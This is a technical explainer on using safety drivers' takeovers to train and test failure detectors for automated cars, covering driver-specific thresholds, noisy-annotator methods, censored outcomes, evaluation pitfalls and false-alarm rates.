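Even with a well-connected schedule, f and the thresholds θ have no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to f and to every θ leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving β. Engineers have to fix the scale by convention, for example by setting the average threshold to 0 and β to 1. A threshold of 0.8 then means that the driver is more tolerant than average. It doesn't show whether the driver is too tolerant, because the average would be 0 even if every driver in the fleet were reckless.

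A shared β also assumes that all drivers are equally consistent. Engineers can give each driver a separate β_d, with lower values for drivers who perceive risk less reliably, but this needs more data from each driver.

### Drivers with few takeovers

A new driver may work for days without a takeover. The best-fitting threshold for that driver is infinite, because any finite value predicts at least some takeovers. To prevent this, engineers can assume that thresholds across the fleet follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and add a penalty for each driver:

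(θ_d − μ)² / (2τ²)

The penalty pulls uncertain estimates towards the fleet's mean, an effect called shrinkage. With μ = 2 and τ = 0.5 in the three-driver example, a driver with no takeovers in 100 scenes gets an estimate of 2.47. After 500 scenes without a takeover, the estimate rises to 2.85. For a driver with thousands of scenes and dozens of takeovers, the penalty makes little difference.

Shrinkage can do harm if the drivers share no scenes. The penalty favours similar thresholds, so the model will fit a difference between the day and night drivers as a difference in risk, which is the mistake it was meant to prevent. Engineers should change the schedule so that drivers share scenes before relying on shrinkage.

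Thresholds also change over time. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* accounts for this among examiners by linking each rater's severity in one period to their severity in the period before. A fleet could likewise estimate one threshold per driver for each software version and penalise large jumps between versions. But if all drivers switch versions on the same day, a change in the car's risk looks the same as a change in everyone's threshold. Running the old and new versions side by side would not fully solve this, since drivers usually know which version they have.

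Some conditions, such as carrying a visitor or having just switched the system on, change the driver's threshold but not the risk. Engineers can add these to θ_d so the detector does not treat them as signs of danger. Rain and darkness don't belong in θ_d because they can affect both the driver and the car.

### Choosing the threshold for the alarm

Using the detector requires choosing how high f(x) must be before an alarm sounds. The fitted thresholds show the level at which each driver takes over, but not whether that level is right. In the three-driver example, most alarms would be needless if the alarm were set at the cautious driver's threshold, and it would miss most failures if set at the tolerant driver's threshold. The fit alone gives no reason to prefer the middle driver's threshold either.

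The right alarm level depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a missed failure is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm should sound whenever the chance of failure exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. To find the score that matches this chance, engineers need scenes whose outcomes they know from review or replay. If 1% of scenes scoring 1.4 and 3% of scenes scoring 1.6 turn out to be failures, the alarm level should be about 1.5. A detector that warns an attentive safety driver and one that stops an empty car can use the same f with different alarm levels.

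### Methods for noisy annotators

Statisticians worked on similar problems long before self-driving cars. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated how often each observer makes each kind of error when the true answer is unknown. Their example was patient records. The method starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote, and then repeats two steps:

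1. It compares each observer's answers with the current best guess to estimate that observer's error rates.
2. It recalculates the probability of each possible true answer, giving more weight to observers with low error rates.

Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, train a classifier while estimating how accurate each labeller is. They wanted to detect cancer in medical images that several radiologists had labelled, without a biopsy to confirm the answer. Each radiologist has a sensitivity, the chance of marking a true cancer, and a specificity, the chance of clearing a harmless spot. The method estimates the true answer from the radiologists' labels, weighted by these rates, and from the classifier's own prediction. A doctor who is right 90% of the time on both cancers and harmless spots outweighs five who are right 60% of the time, whereas a majority vote would side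 with the five.

For the three drivers, the method would treat a takeover by the cautious driver as weak evidence of a failure, since only 34% of that driver's takeovers respond to real failures, and a takeover by the tolerant driver as near-certain evidence. This is better than treating every takeover alike.

However, both methods assume that a person's error rate is the same for every example with the same true answer. This is false for the cautious driver, who takes over needlessly in 4.5% of harmless scenes: all those with risk between 1.5 and 2.0, and none of the safer ones. Raykar and colleagues accept that the assumption is not entirely true of radiologists either, since some are better at finding certain kinds of lesion.

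Item response models, which come from educational testing, drop this assumption. In the simplest kind, the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer depends on the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (2024) adds item difficulty to the Dawid–Skene approach. It also warns against reducing the result to a single "best" label for each item, so engineers should train on the estimated probabilities. The driver-threshold model is a Rasch model in which a neural network predicts each scene's risk from the recording. An ordinary Rasch model would have to estimate each scene's risk separately, which is impossible from a single driver's decision.

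Having only one label per scene also breaks the Dawid–Skene method. With one driver in each scene, the majority vote is that driver's decision, so every driver appears never to make a mistake. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, avoid this by training a classifier on all the labels and treating its predictions as provisionally correct. A worker who labels at random will disagree with the classifier more often than a careful worker will. The method works if workers receive examples at random and each labels enough of them. Khetan et al. also found that, with a fixed budget and reasonably good workers, labeling many examples once is better than labeling fewer examples several times.

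*Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion* also recovers each annotator's error rates from one label per example. Both methods suit random mistakes better than differences in caution. A classifier trained on a fleet's takeovers tends to match the median driver, so it would rate drivers by their distance from the median, even if the median is wrong.

| Method | Estimate for each person | Result with one label per scene |
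|---|---|---|
| Dawid and Skene | Rate of each kind of error | Everyone looks perfect |
| Raykar and colleagues | Sensitivity and specificity | Everyone looks perfect if it starts from the majority vote without prior assumptions |
| Khetan and colleagues | Rate of each kind of error | Usable with random assignment |
| Rasch model | Severity | Cannot separate severity from the scene |
| Driver-threshold model | Takeover threshold | Usable if drivers share similar scenes |

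### What reviewed clips add

Engineers can compare drivers who share routes, but the traffic is never quite the same on two trips. If every driver also judges the same 50 recordings, differences in their answers cannot come from the scenes. Engineers can add these judgements to the training data as extra decisions by the same drivers. Drivers may act later when watching a recording than when in a car, so the model needs an extra parameter for the average difference.

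The model can include reviewers as it does drivers, each with their own threshold. Reviewers can also judge scenes in which the driver did not take over, which helps distinguish a tolerant driver from an easy route. Clips with known outcomes tie the arbitrary scale of f to actual failures, which neither shared routes nor more takeovers can do.

### Modelling disengagement every quarter of a second

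So far, each scene has involved a single decision. In traffic, a driver keeps deciding as the risk changes, so the timing of a takeover is informative too. Wang and Zhou use this timing in their model of assisted cars closing in on the vehicle ahead. They follow each episode for up to three seconds in quarter-second steps. At each step, the model estimates the chance that the system will disengage before the next step, given that it has not yet disengaged.

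Their main measure of urgency is looming, the closing speed divided by the gap. A car closing at 5 m/s on a vehicle 40 metres ahead has a looming of 0.125 per second, which corresponds to a time-to-collision of eight seconds. To judge whether that is more than a human would allow, they fitted a model of human braking to 822 cases in which the driver had taken over and kept following the same vehicle. The model starts from the car's state one second earlier and simulates how a human would have driven up to the present. If the simulated human would now be closing at 4.6 m/s at the same gap, looming would be 0.115 per second, and the assisted car's "excess looming" is the difference, 0.01 per second.

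The model predicts disengagement from the time since the episode began, the closing speed, looming, the rate of change of looming, excess looming, and control variables such as the car's speed. The main analysis covers 1,887 episodes and 308 disengagements. Each additional 0.01 of excess looming raises the odds of disengagement in the next quarter-second by about 20% (95% interval: 11% to 31%). If the chance of disengagement were 2% in every quarter-second, an additional 0.01 throughout would raise it to 2.4%, and the chance over three seconds would rise from 22% to 25%.

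Adding excess looming improved detection modestly, raising AUROC from 0.756 to 0.765. A more flexible model that used the car's recent motion did about as well without excess looming. When the alarm was set to sound in 5.3% of the episodes without a disengagement, the model detected 48% of disengagements, and 29% at least one second ahead.

The formula has no term for the driver, so it describes an average threshold. When Wang and Zhou compared episodes from the same drive, which holds the driver constant, the increase in odds was about 13%. Subtracting a driver-specific threshold θ_d in each step would turn their formula into a driver-threshold model. A patient driver, who lets looming rise for many steps without taking over, would receive a higher threshold. But the 308 disengagements are spread over 182 drivers, an average of fewer than two each, so most estimates would depend heavily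 on shrinkage.

### Models of the decision to intervene

*MILE*, a robotics paper by Korkmaz and Bıyık, models the person's thinking in more detail. It assumes that people decide whether to intervene before they see the robot's next action, so the decision depends on what they expect the robot to do. One neural network learns this expectation from the record of interventions, and a second learns how the robot should act. For a safety driver, the equivalent would be a belief about how the car handles junctions, which may be out of date after a software update.

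The researchers set the model's threshold, c, by hand for each task instead of estimating it for each person. In a study with ten participants, the model predicted interventions better than both a neural network without this structure and a baseline that always predicted no intervention. A natural extension would be to replace c with a separate threshold, c_d, for each person. The researchers note that the model considers only the current state, whereas people may wait to see whether a robot recovers.

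In the *Q-OIL* study, eight people supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks, producing about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers had trained a reference model to estimate the value of each state, which is higher when the robot is closer to completing the task. People tended to intervene after this value had stalled or fallen. The quality of the robot's current action was nearly the same whether or not they intervened.

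The resulting model has two probabilities of intervention:

- α, if V(now) − V(k steps ago) is below δ
- β, otherwise

Here V is the value, k is the number of steps to look back, and δ is the least progress that people tolerate. This β is a probability, unrelated to the β in the driver-threshold model. The researchers fitted one set of numbers to all participants and tested the model on data they had held back:

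| Model | Predicted interventions that were correct | Actual interventions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Recent progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Quality of current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Random, at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |

Progress predicts interventions better, but more than four in five predictions based on it are still wrong. Some of those errors may come from differences between people, which a single δ cannot represent. The comparison did not include *MILE* itself. According to the study, participants intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If their instructions used similar words, that would partly explain why progress was the better predictor.

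For cars, the finding suggests that f should use several seconds of driving rather than a single moment. It also raises a problem, because a car that hesitates at a junction may make no progress and still be safe. Engineers could add a separate term for stalled progress to the takeover model and leave it out when they calculate the alarm. The model could then attribute some takeovers to impatience, if the data include enough cars that stalled safely and enough that were in danger while moving.

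### Learning when the takeover hides the outcome

All these models predict what people do. Training on actual outcomes, such as collisions, would keep the labels from depending on the driver's threshold, but takeovers prevent many of those outcomes, so they are missing from the data. Medical data has the same gap when doctors save a patient who would have died without treatment.

*Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions* (Dyagilev and Saria, 2015) shows how badly this can mislead a model. In its simulated disease, either a patient's temperature or white blood cell count rises until the patient dies or receives treatment. In the training data, doctors often treated high temperatures but never high cell counts. Patients with high temperatures therefore often survived, and a standard model learned that a high temperature was not very dangerous. When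 tested on patients whose doctors treated only high cell counts, the model had an AUROC of 0.510, no better than guessing. The AUROC was 0.974 when neither the training data nor the test data included treatment.

Their alternative learns from comparisons in which an expert looks at two patients, or one patient at two times, and says which is more ill. The learned score has to put the pairs in the right order and change smoothly over time. This score reached an AUROC of at least 0.978 in the same test, but the simulation made this easy because an error-free rule based on the two measurements generated the comparisons. On real intensive-care records, the learned scores ranked the severity of sepsis better than established clinical scores did, but the guideline used to judge the ranking had also supplied the training comparisons.

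Comparisons would suit takeovers well. A reviewer who watches two clips and picks the more dangerous one does not need a threshold, because it cancels out:

(f(x) − θ) − (f(x′) − θ) = f(x) − f(x′)

Two reviewers who perceive risk equally well should therefore give the same answer, even if one is more cautious than the other. Comparisons only rank scenes by risk, so engineers still have to set the alarm level another way. The smoothness rule would also have to be much weaker than for sepsis, because a scene can become dangerous in the half-second it takes a child to step off the kerb.

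Differences between drivers can also reveal some of the hidden outcomes. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, study cases such as bail, where if a judge refuses release, nobody learns whether the defendant would have reoffended. If courts assign judges at random, a lenient judge reveals outcomes that a strict one would have hidden.

Imagine two drivers who each meet 1,000 scenes that look alike in the recordings:

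| Driver | Lets the car continue | Near misses seen | Takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 900 | 2 | 100 |
| Tolerant | 980 | 10 | 20 |

The tolerant driver let the car continue in 80 more scenes than the cautious driver and saw eight more near misses, so one in ten of those extra scenes was dangerous. Engineers can use this rate to estimate how often the takeovers that only the cautious driver made prevented a near miss.

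It does not give the rate for all 1,000 scenes. Chen and colleagues have a formula for that rate. Here the formula gives the same 10%, but the true rate cannot exceed 3%, even if all 20 of the tolerant driver's takeovers prevented a near miss. The formula assumes that the difference between decision-makers is unrelated to any danger missing from the recorded data. Drivers with different thresholds violate this assumption, because they agree about very safe scenes and disagree about riskier ones. Chen and colleagues themselves consider the assumption too strong, and also derive the range of rates that the data allow, which here is 1% to 3%. They then train a classifier to do well across that range.

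For every kind of scene, the method needs some drivers who let the car continue. No safety driver should do that when the car is heading for a pedestrian, so replay remains the only way to estimate what would have happened without a takeover in those scenes.

### Trials with real drivers

None of the studies described here estimated each safety driver's threshold from takeovers and used it to train a failure detector. The methods for modelling annotators come from medicine, image labelling and examinations, and the models of intervention come from robotics. Kuhn had thousands of disengagements from cars with safety drivers but did not report who was driving. Wang and Zhou had data that identified each driver, but these were ordinary drivers rather than safety drivers.

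The closest test on the road is the cruise-control study by Varotto and colleagues. It estimated a term for each of 23 drivers together with the effects of traffic. All 23 drove the same motorway route at rush hour, so their scenes overlapped far more than those in ADAS-TO, where people drove their own cars on their own roads. But the study aimed to explain the drivers' decisions, and nobody trained a detector on the result.

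## Testing a detector trained on takeovers

Engineers usually test a detector on recordings that they kept out of training. If the labels in those recordings are takeovers by the same drivers, the test is circular. The detector scores higher when it flags the moments where drivers took over needlessly, and its score doesn't drop when it misses dangers that the drivers also missed.

### Scoring a perfect detector against three drivers

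In the three-driver example, a real failure is any scene with R above 2. A perfect detector sounds its alarm in exactly those scenes, 228 times in each driver's 10,000. If engineers score it against takeovers, they get these results:

| Driver | Takeovers | Takeovers with an alarm | Alarms with a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 668 | 34% | 100% |
| Middle | 228 | 100% | 100% |
| Tolerant | 62 | 100% | 27% |
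| Pooled | 958 | 54% | 76% |

An engineer with only the cautious driver's log would conclude that the detector misses two-thirds of failures. An engineer with only the tolerant driver's log would conclude that almost three-quarters of its alarms are false. A detector that sounds an alarm at 1.5 would match the cautious driver's log perfectly, but two-thirds of its alarms would be needless.

The problem does not show up in AUROC. A detector that scores every scene by its true risk has an AUROC of 1 against each of the three drivers, because the drivers rank scenes identically and differ only in the level of risk at which they take over. Engineers therefore need to examine the detector's alarms as well as its ranking.

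Every driver's row in the table has at least one 100%, because every alarm coincides with a takeover when the alarm level is above the driver's threshold, and every takeover comes with an alarm when it is below. Real drivers perceive risk less accurately, so their figures will be lower. But if a detector does badly on both measures against the same driver, different thresholds cannot fully explain the result, and either the detector or the driver is ranking scenes poorly.

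### Splitting by driver, route and software version

Engineers should hold out whole drivers rather than individual clips. Wang and Zhou did this even for the model of human braking that supplies one of their detector's inputs. For each test driver, they fitted that model without the driver's own data.

Testing with new drivers on familiar routes doesn't show whether the detector works in a new place or with new software. Suppose a fleet has 12 drivers, six routes and three software versions, with the mileage spread evenly. Engineers hold out three drivers, two routes and the latest version. They can test each change separately to see which one lowers the score, then test all three together. The combined test is the closest to real use, but it leaves little data. Only one recording in 36 has a new driver, a new route and the new version, and only a third have none of these and can be used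 for training. With 2,500 takeovers, that means about 70 for the combined test and 830 for training.

A failure detector's score can fall on new tasks. *ActProbe* (2026) describes a detector that reads a robot's planned actions. In one set of tests, its AUROC over whole attempts was 0.916 on tasks from training and 0.879 on new ones. A quarter of the way through an attempt, when a warning would be more useful, its score was 79.5 on tasks from training and 74.7 on new ones.

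Even on new routes, a detector can score well by recognising difficult places. Suppose drivers take over in 20 of 100 passes through a junction and in two of 100 passes along a quiet road. A detector that gives every junction scene a score of 0.8 and every road scene 0.2 has an AUROC of 0.73 overall, but only 0.5 within each place, because it cannot distinguish passes where the driver took over from those where the driver did not.

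Researchers who predict failures of language-model agents have the same problem with hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) measures how well a predictor separates successes from failures on the same task. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a study of coding agents, recommends reporting this figure alongside the pooled AUROC. In driving, Wang and Zhou came close to this comparison by choosing uninterrupted episodes from the same drives as the takeovers, with similar starting speeds.

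### Recordings of unequal length

The length of a recording can also reveal its label. In many robot tests, a successful attempt ends as soon as the robot finishes, while a failed one continues until time runs out. An alarm that sounds after a fixed number of steps will then catch the failures without using any sensor.

*EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared such a clock with FIPER, a robot failure detector from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025). The comparison used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. The clock matched or beat FIPER on four of five tasks, including one where it scored 0.971 against FIPER's 0.712. In a separate experiment with 816 new attempts, changing only the rule for ending an attempt raised the clock's balanced accuracy from 0.500 to 0.965. The clock did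 not significantly beat FIPER on a measure that also gives credit for early alarms.

In cars the bias is reversed, because a takeover ends the automated drive early. A longer, uninterrupted drive gives the detector more chances to raise a false alarm. Using clips of equal length, such as Kuhn's ten-second sequences, avoids this bias. Engineers can also check whether a timer started when the system is switched on performs as well as their detector.

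### A test set with known outcomes

Testing the detector only against takeover labels would be circular, so engineers need some test scenes whose labels come from review or replay. These scenes should include takeovers, alarms without a takeover, and a random sample of ordinary driving. Reviewers should not see the detector's score, and engineers should not use these scenes to choose the alarm level.

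The sample of ordinary driving matters because a detector trained on takeovers may miss the same dangers that the drivers missed. In the three-driver log, the drivers took over in 76% of the real failures and missed the other 24%. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the first group and 40% of the second. Its true catch rate is 78%, but a test that includes only takeovers, even correctly reviewed ones, would put it at 90%. Engineers must also weight each sampled scene by the number of scenes it represents.

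Engineers should report results for each driver, with a confidence interval. If a detector catches 16 of a driver's 20 justified takeovers, the 95% interval runs from about 58% to 92%, so a ten-point difference between two such drivers could easily be due to chance. When most drivers have only a few takeovers, engineers can pool the drivers into cautious, middle and tolerant groups, using thresholds estimated from separate recordings.

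The same test set can show whether the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 20% of scenes scoring 0.2 are failures. Kuhn's thesis describes a common correction called temperature scaling, which, for a detector with two classes, divides the log-odds of every score by a constant T. Engineers choose T on separate data. With T = 2, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91. The order of the scenes stays the same, so AUROC does not change. If engineers choose T using takeovers, the corrected score still estimates the chance of a takeover rather than a failure.

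### False alarms per hour

Kuhn's combined detector caught over 86% of disengagements seven seconds ahead, with a false positive rate below 15%, on a test set in which half the sequences were failures. To see what this could mean on the road, assume one takeover an hour and one decision every ten seconds. Both assumptions are illustrative, and Kuhn reports neither figure. An hour then contains 360 decisions, of which 359 are not failures:

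- **Correct alarms:** 0.86 × 1 = 0.86
- **False alarms:** 0.15 × 359 ≈ 54
- **Precision:** 0.86 / (0.86 + 54) ≈ 1.6%

The driver would hear an alarm about once a minute, and roughly one alarm in 64 would precede a takeover. To reduce false alarms to one an hour, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.28%.

Some of the 54 alarms may be correct, because the driver may have missed a needed takeover. But missed takeovers would have to be very common to change the result much. Even if the driver missed one needed takeover for every one made, and the detector caught 86% of those too, precision would rise only to about 3.1%. The 54 alarms are still worth reviewing, because they can reveal dangers missing from the takeover log.

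The calculation also treats every decision as a separate alarm, but one awkward junction may set off several in a row, which a driver would experience as a single warning. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) therefore groups consecutive alarms into events. Even with one false event every two minutes, the study's RiskMonitor-G detected only 34% to 54% of collision episodes, rising to 71% to 84% with one every 30 seconds.

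The test data contained only 50 minutes of driving, too little to measure a rate of one false alarm an hour. Engineers would need about 100 hours to estimate that rate to within roughly 20%. They would also need continuous recordings. Wang and Zhou's false-alarm rate of 5.3%, for example, is a share of selected episodes, so engineers can't convert it into a rate per hour unless they know how often such episodes occur.

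In the BATON study of ordinary drivers, Wang and colleagues measured how many takeovers a detector could catch at one false alarm an hour. Their best model caught 28% when its inputs included the driver's actions and at most 2% when they did not. Detectors may do better with safety drivers, who have fewer routine reasons to take over.

An alarm level chosen on one set of drives may also give a different alert rate on another. *TriDrive* (2026) set the alarm levels of three driver-monitoring systems to give 20 alerts an hour on validation drives. On the test drives, with driver assistance on, the systems gave 14.1, 12.9 and 24.8 alerts an hour.

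### Whether acting on an alarm helps

A correct alarm can still come too late or prompt a response that makes things worse. To measure an alarm's value, engineers need to compare what happens with and without the response, starting from the same situation. They can do this with simulated robots but not on the road.

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,562 attempts at moving objects with a simulated robot arm, of which 262 failed. They repeatedly saved the full state of the simulator and the robot's controller, then ran 128,340 continuations from these saved states. In some, the robot carried on, and in others it first made a scripted recovery movement, such as pausing, releasing the object and backing away.

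A state counted as recoverable if a continuation from it had an estimated chance of success of at least one half. In one of the two main tests, 66 attempts failed. Of these, 14 contained a recoverable state if the robot could only carry on, and 34 did if it could also use the recovery movement, so the value of an alarm depended on what the robot could do in response.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated whether it was worth stopping the robot after an alarm and starting again. They set the cost of a reset at 1 and the cost of a typical successful attempt at 0.1. One simple monitor sounded when the arm had barely moved for some time. It caught 87.9% of failures and saved an average of 0.09 on each, because stopping early saved time. A false alarm cost about 1.24, since it interrupted a good attempt and required a reset and a fresh start. There were 0.159 failures for every success,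 so the highest affordable false-alarm rate was

0.159 × 0.879 × 0.09 / 1.24 ≈ 1.0%

The detector gave false alarms in 7.25% of successful attempts, and acting on its alarms increased the cost of each completed task by 0.0835. Even a detector that identified every failure at the start would increase that cost if it gave false alarms in more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts, depending on the test.

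The monitors did well on standard measures of detection and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons. But none of 15 comparisons showed that acting on their alarms clearly reduced losses relative to never intervening. When the robot responded with the recovery movement instead of a reset, the extra loss fell by a factor of 3 to 13, but the two main tests still showed no clear benefit. One monitor did reduce losses in a test where 34% of attempts failed.

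These figures do not transfer to cars, because every failure in the study was a robot running out of time. A crash is far worse than a few wasted seconds, so many more false alarms are acceptable in a car. Engineers can still make the same comparison for cars by replaying a scene with and without an automatic braking response.

Language-model agents provide a second example. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small language model, which they called a critic, to predict when an agent would fail. They tested it on tasks that were not in its training data, and its AUROC was 0.94. They then let it intervene by undoing the agent's last action or adding a warning. The table shows the share of tasks completed when the critic undid actions, using its uncorrected scores:

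| Agent | Questions, no critic | Questions, with critic | Household tasks, no critic | Household tasks, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 53.3% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% | 16.1% | 16.6% |

The same critic left one agent's success rate on questions unchanged and cut another's by 26 points. Calibrating its scores did not prevent the loss. For Qwen-3-8B, intervening just as often but at random moments led to 49% success, compared with 51% for the calibrated critic, so most of the harm came from interrupting the agent at all. Even a perfect predictor would have raised success on the questions by only 4 to 8 points.

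Vasudev and colleagues explain the results with a simple rule. Let p be the failure rate without intervention, r the share of failures that intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it spoils. Intervention raises the success rate when pr > (1 − p)d, or

p > d / (r + d)

They recommend estimating these rates in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks. In their pilot on household tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so intervention would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the tasks. It failed 89%. In the full test, the largest statistically significant gain was 2.8 points.

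The rule is much harder to satisfy when failures are rare. If there is one failure in 360 decisions, as assumed earlier, and alarms prevent half of the failures, they must cause a new failure in fewer than 0.14% of safe decisions. If they sound in 15% of safe decisions, no more than about one false alarm in 108 can cause a failure as serious as those they prevent. A quiet chime might meet that limit, though sudden braking in traffic might not.

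A fleet can test a detector trained on takeovers by running it on every drive but silencing its alarm on a random half. Engineers can then compare near misses and needless braking between the two halves. The silent drives also provide takeovers that the alarm did not prompt, which are useful because a driver who takes over in response to an alarm makes it look correct even if it was false.

### Detectors trained without failure labels

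Some detectors learn only from successful driving or robot attempts and flag anything different. They are a useful comparison because they do not learn the drivers' thresholds for taking over. In Kuhn's tests, detectors trained on disengagements did far better than the *Arguing Machines* method. They also beat a method that used disagreement between five steering networks. The best camera-based detector had an AUROC of 0.917, compared with 0.635 for the five-network method. But the test labels were also disengagements, which favoured the detectors trained on them. A reviewed test set would make the comparison fairer.

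More recent comparisons give a less clear advantage to failure labels. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested detectors for language-model agents on 165 runs, only 21 of which succeeded:

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| No failure labels | 0.842 |
| Trained on labelled runs | 0.793 |
| Three signals, combined using labels | 0.862 |

The study attributes the labelled detector's weak result to the small number of successes. A fleet instead has plenty of uninterrupted driving and few failures. More labelled data improved the robot failure detector in *RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026), whose average precision rose from 0.46 to 0.72 when the number of labelled attempts increased from 52 to 100.

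*RESCUE* also includes both kinds of detector. One followed the design of *SAFE* (2025), which trains on successful and failed robot attempts. It ranked failures well, but an alarm level meant to give 5% false alarms gave 26.5% on new tasks. Acting on its alarms added 0.50 to the cost of each completed task, compared with 0.08 and 0.06 for two simple monitors that used no failure labels. The comparison was uneven because the simple monitors ran on familiar tasks.

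Detectors trained without failure labels can raise false alarms, because unusual situations are often harmless. *SAFE* criticizes methods that treat an unfamiliar task as a failure for this reason. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) adds a second stage, in which a model that interprets images and text separates real failures from harmless oddities. The full method improved accuracy by 17.38% on a set of robot failures. In traffic, a detector that flags only unusual situations might raise a needless alarm at a carnival float and miss a car calmly driving through a red light.

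Engineers can run a detector trained on takeovers alongside one trained without failure labels and review the scenes where they disagree. If only the detector trained without failure labels raises an alarm, the safety drivers may have overlooked a danger. If only the takeover detector raises one, it may have recognised a kind of failure from its training data, or it may have learned from takeovers that drivers made out of caution.

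### Symptoms and likely causes

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The score collapses on held-out drivers | The detector learned particular drivers' thresholds or habits | See whether the training drivers shared routes and shifts |
| The score holds for new drivers but collapses on new routes | The detector learned which places are difficult | Calculate AUROC within each place |
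| The score collapses when engineers hide the driver's actions | The detector recognises takeovers already under way | End every clip before the driver's first action |
| A clock does as well as the detector | Failure and non-failure recordings differ in length | Use clips of equal length |
| Cautious drivers often take over without an alarm, and tolerant drivers often ignore alarms | The drivers have different thresholds, and the detector may be right | Compare the alarms with reviewed outcomes |
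| The detector matches takeovers well but reviewed outcomes poorly | The detector copies the drivers' errors | Correct the labels or estimate each driver's threshold |
| Alarms are far more frequent on the road than in the test | The test set had too many failures, or the alarm level does not transfer | Count false alarms per hour of continuous driving |
| The score falls after a software release | The car fails in new ways, or the drivers' trust has changed | Review scenes from both versions |
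| Alarms precede failures, but outcomes do not improve | The alarms come too late, or the response causes harm | Compare drives with silent and audible alarms |
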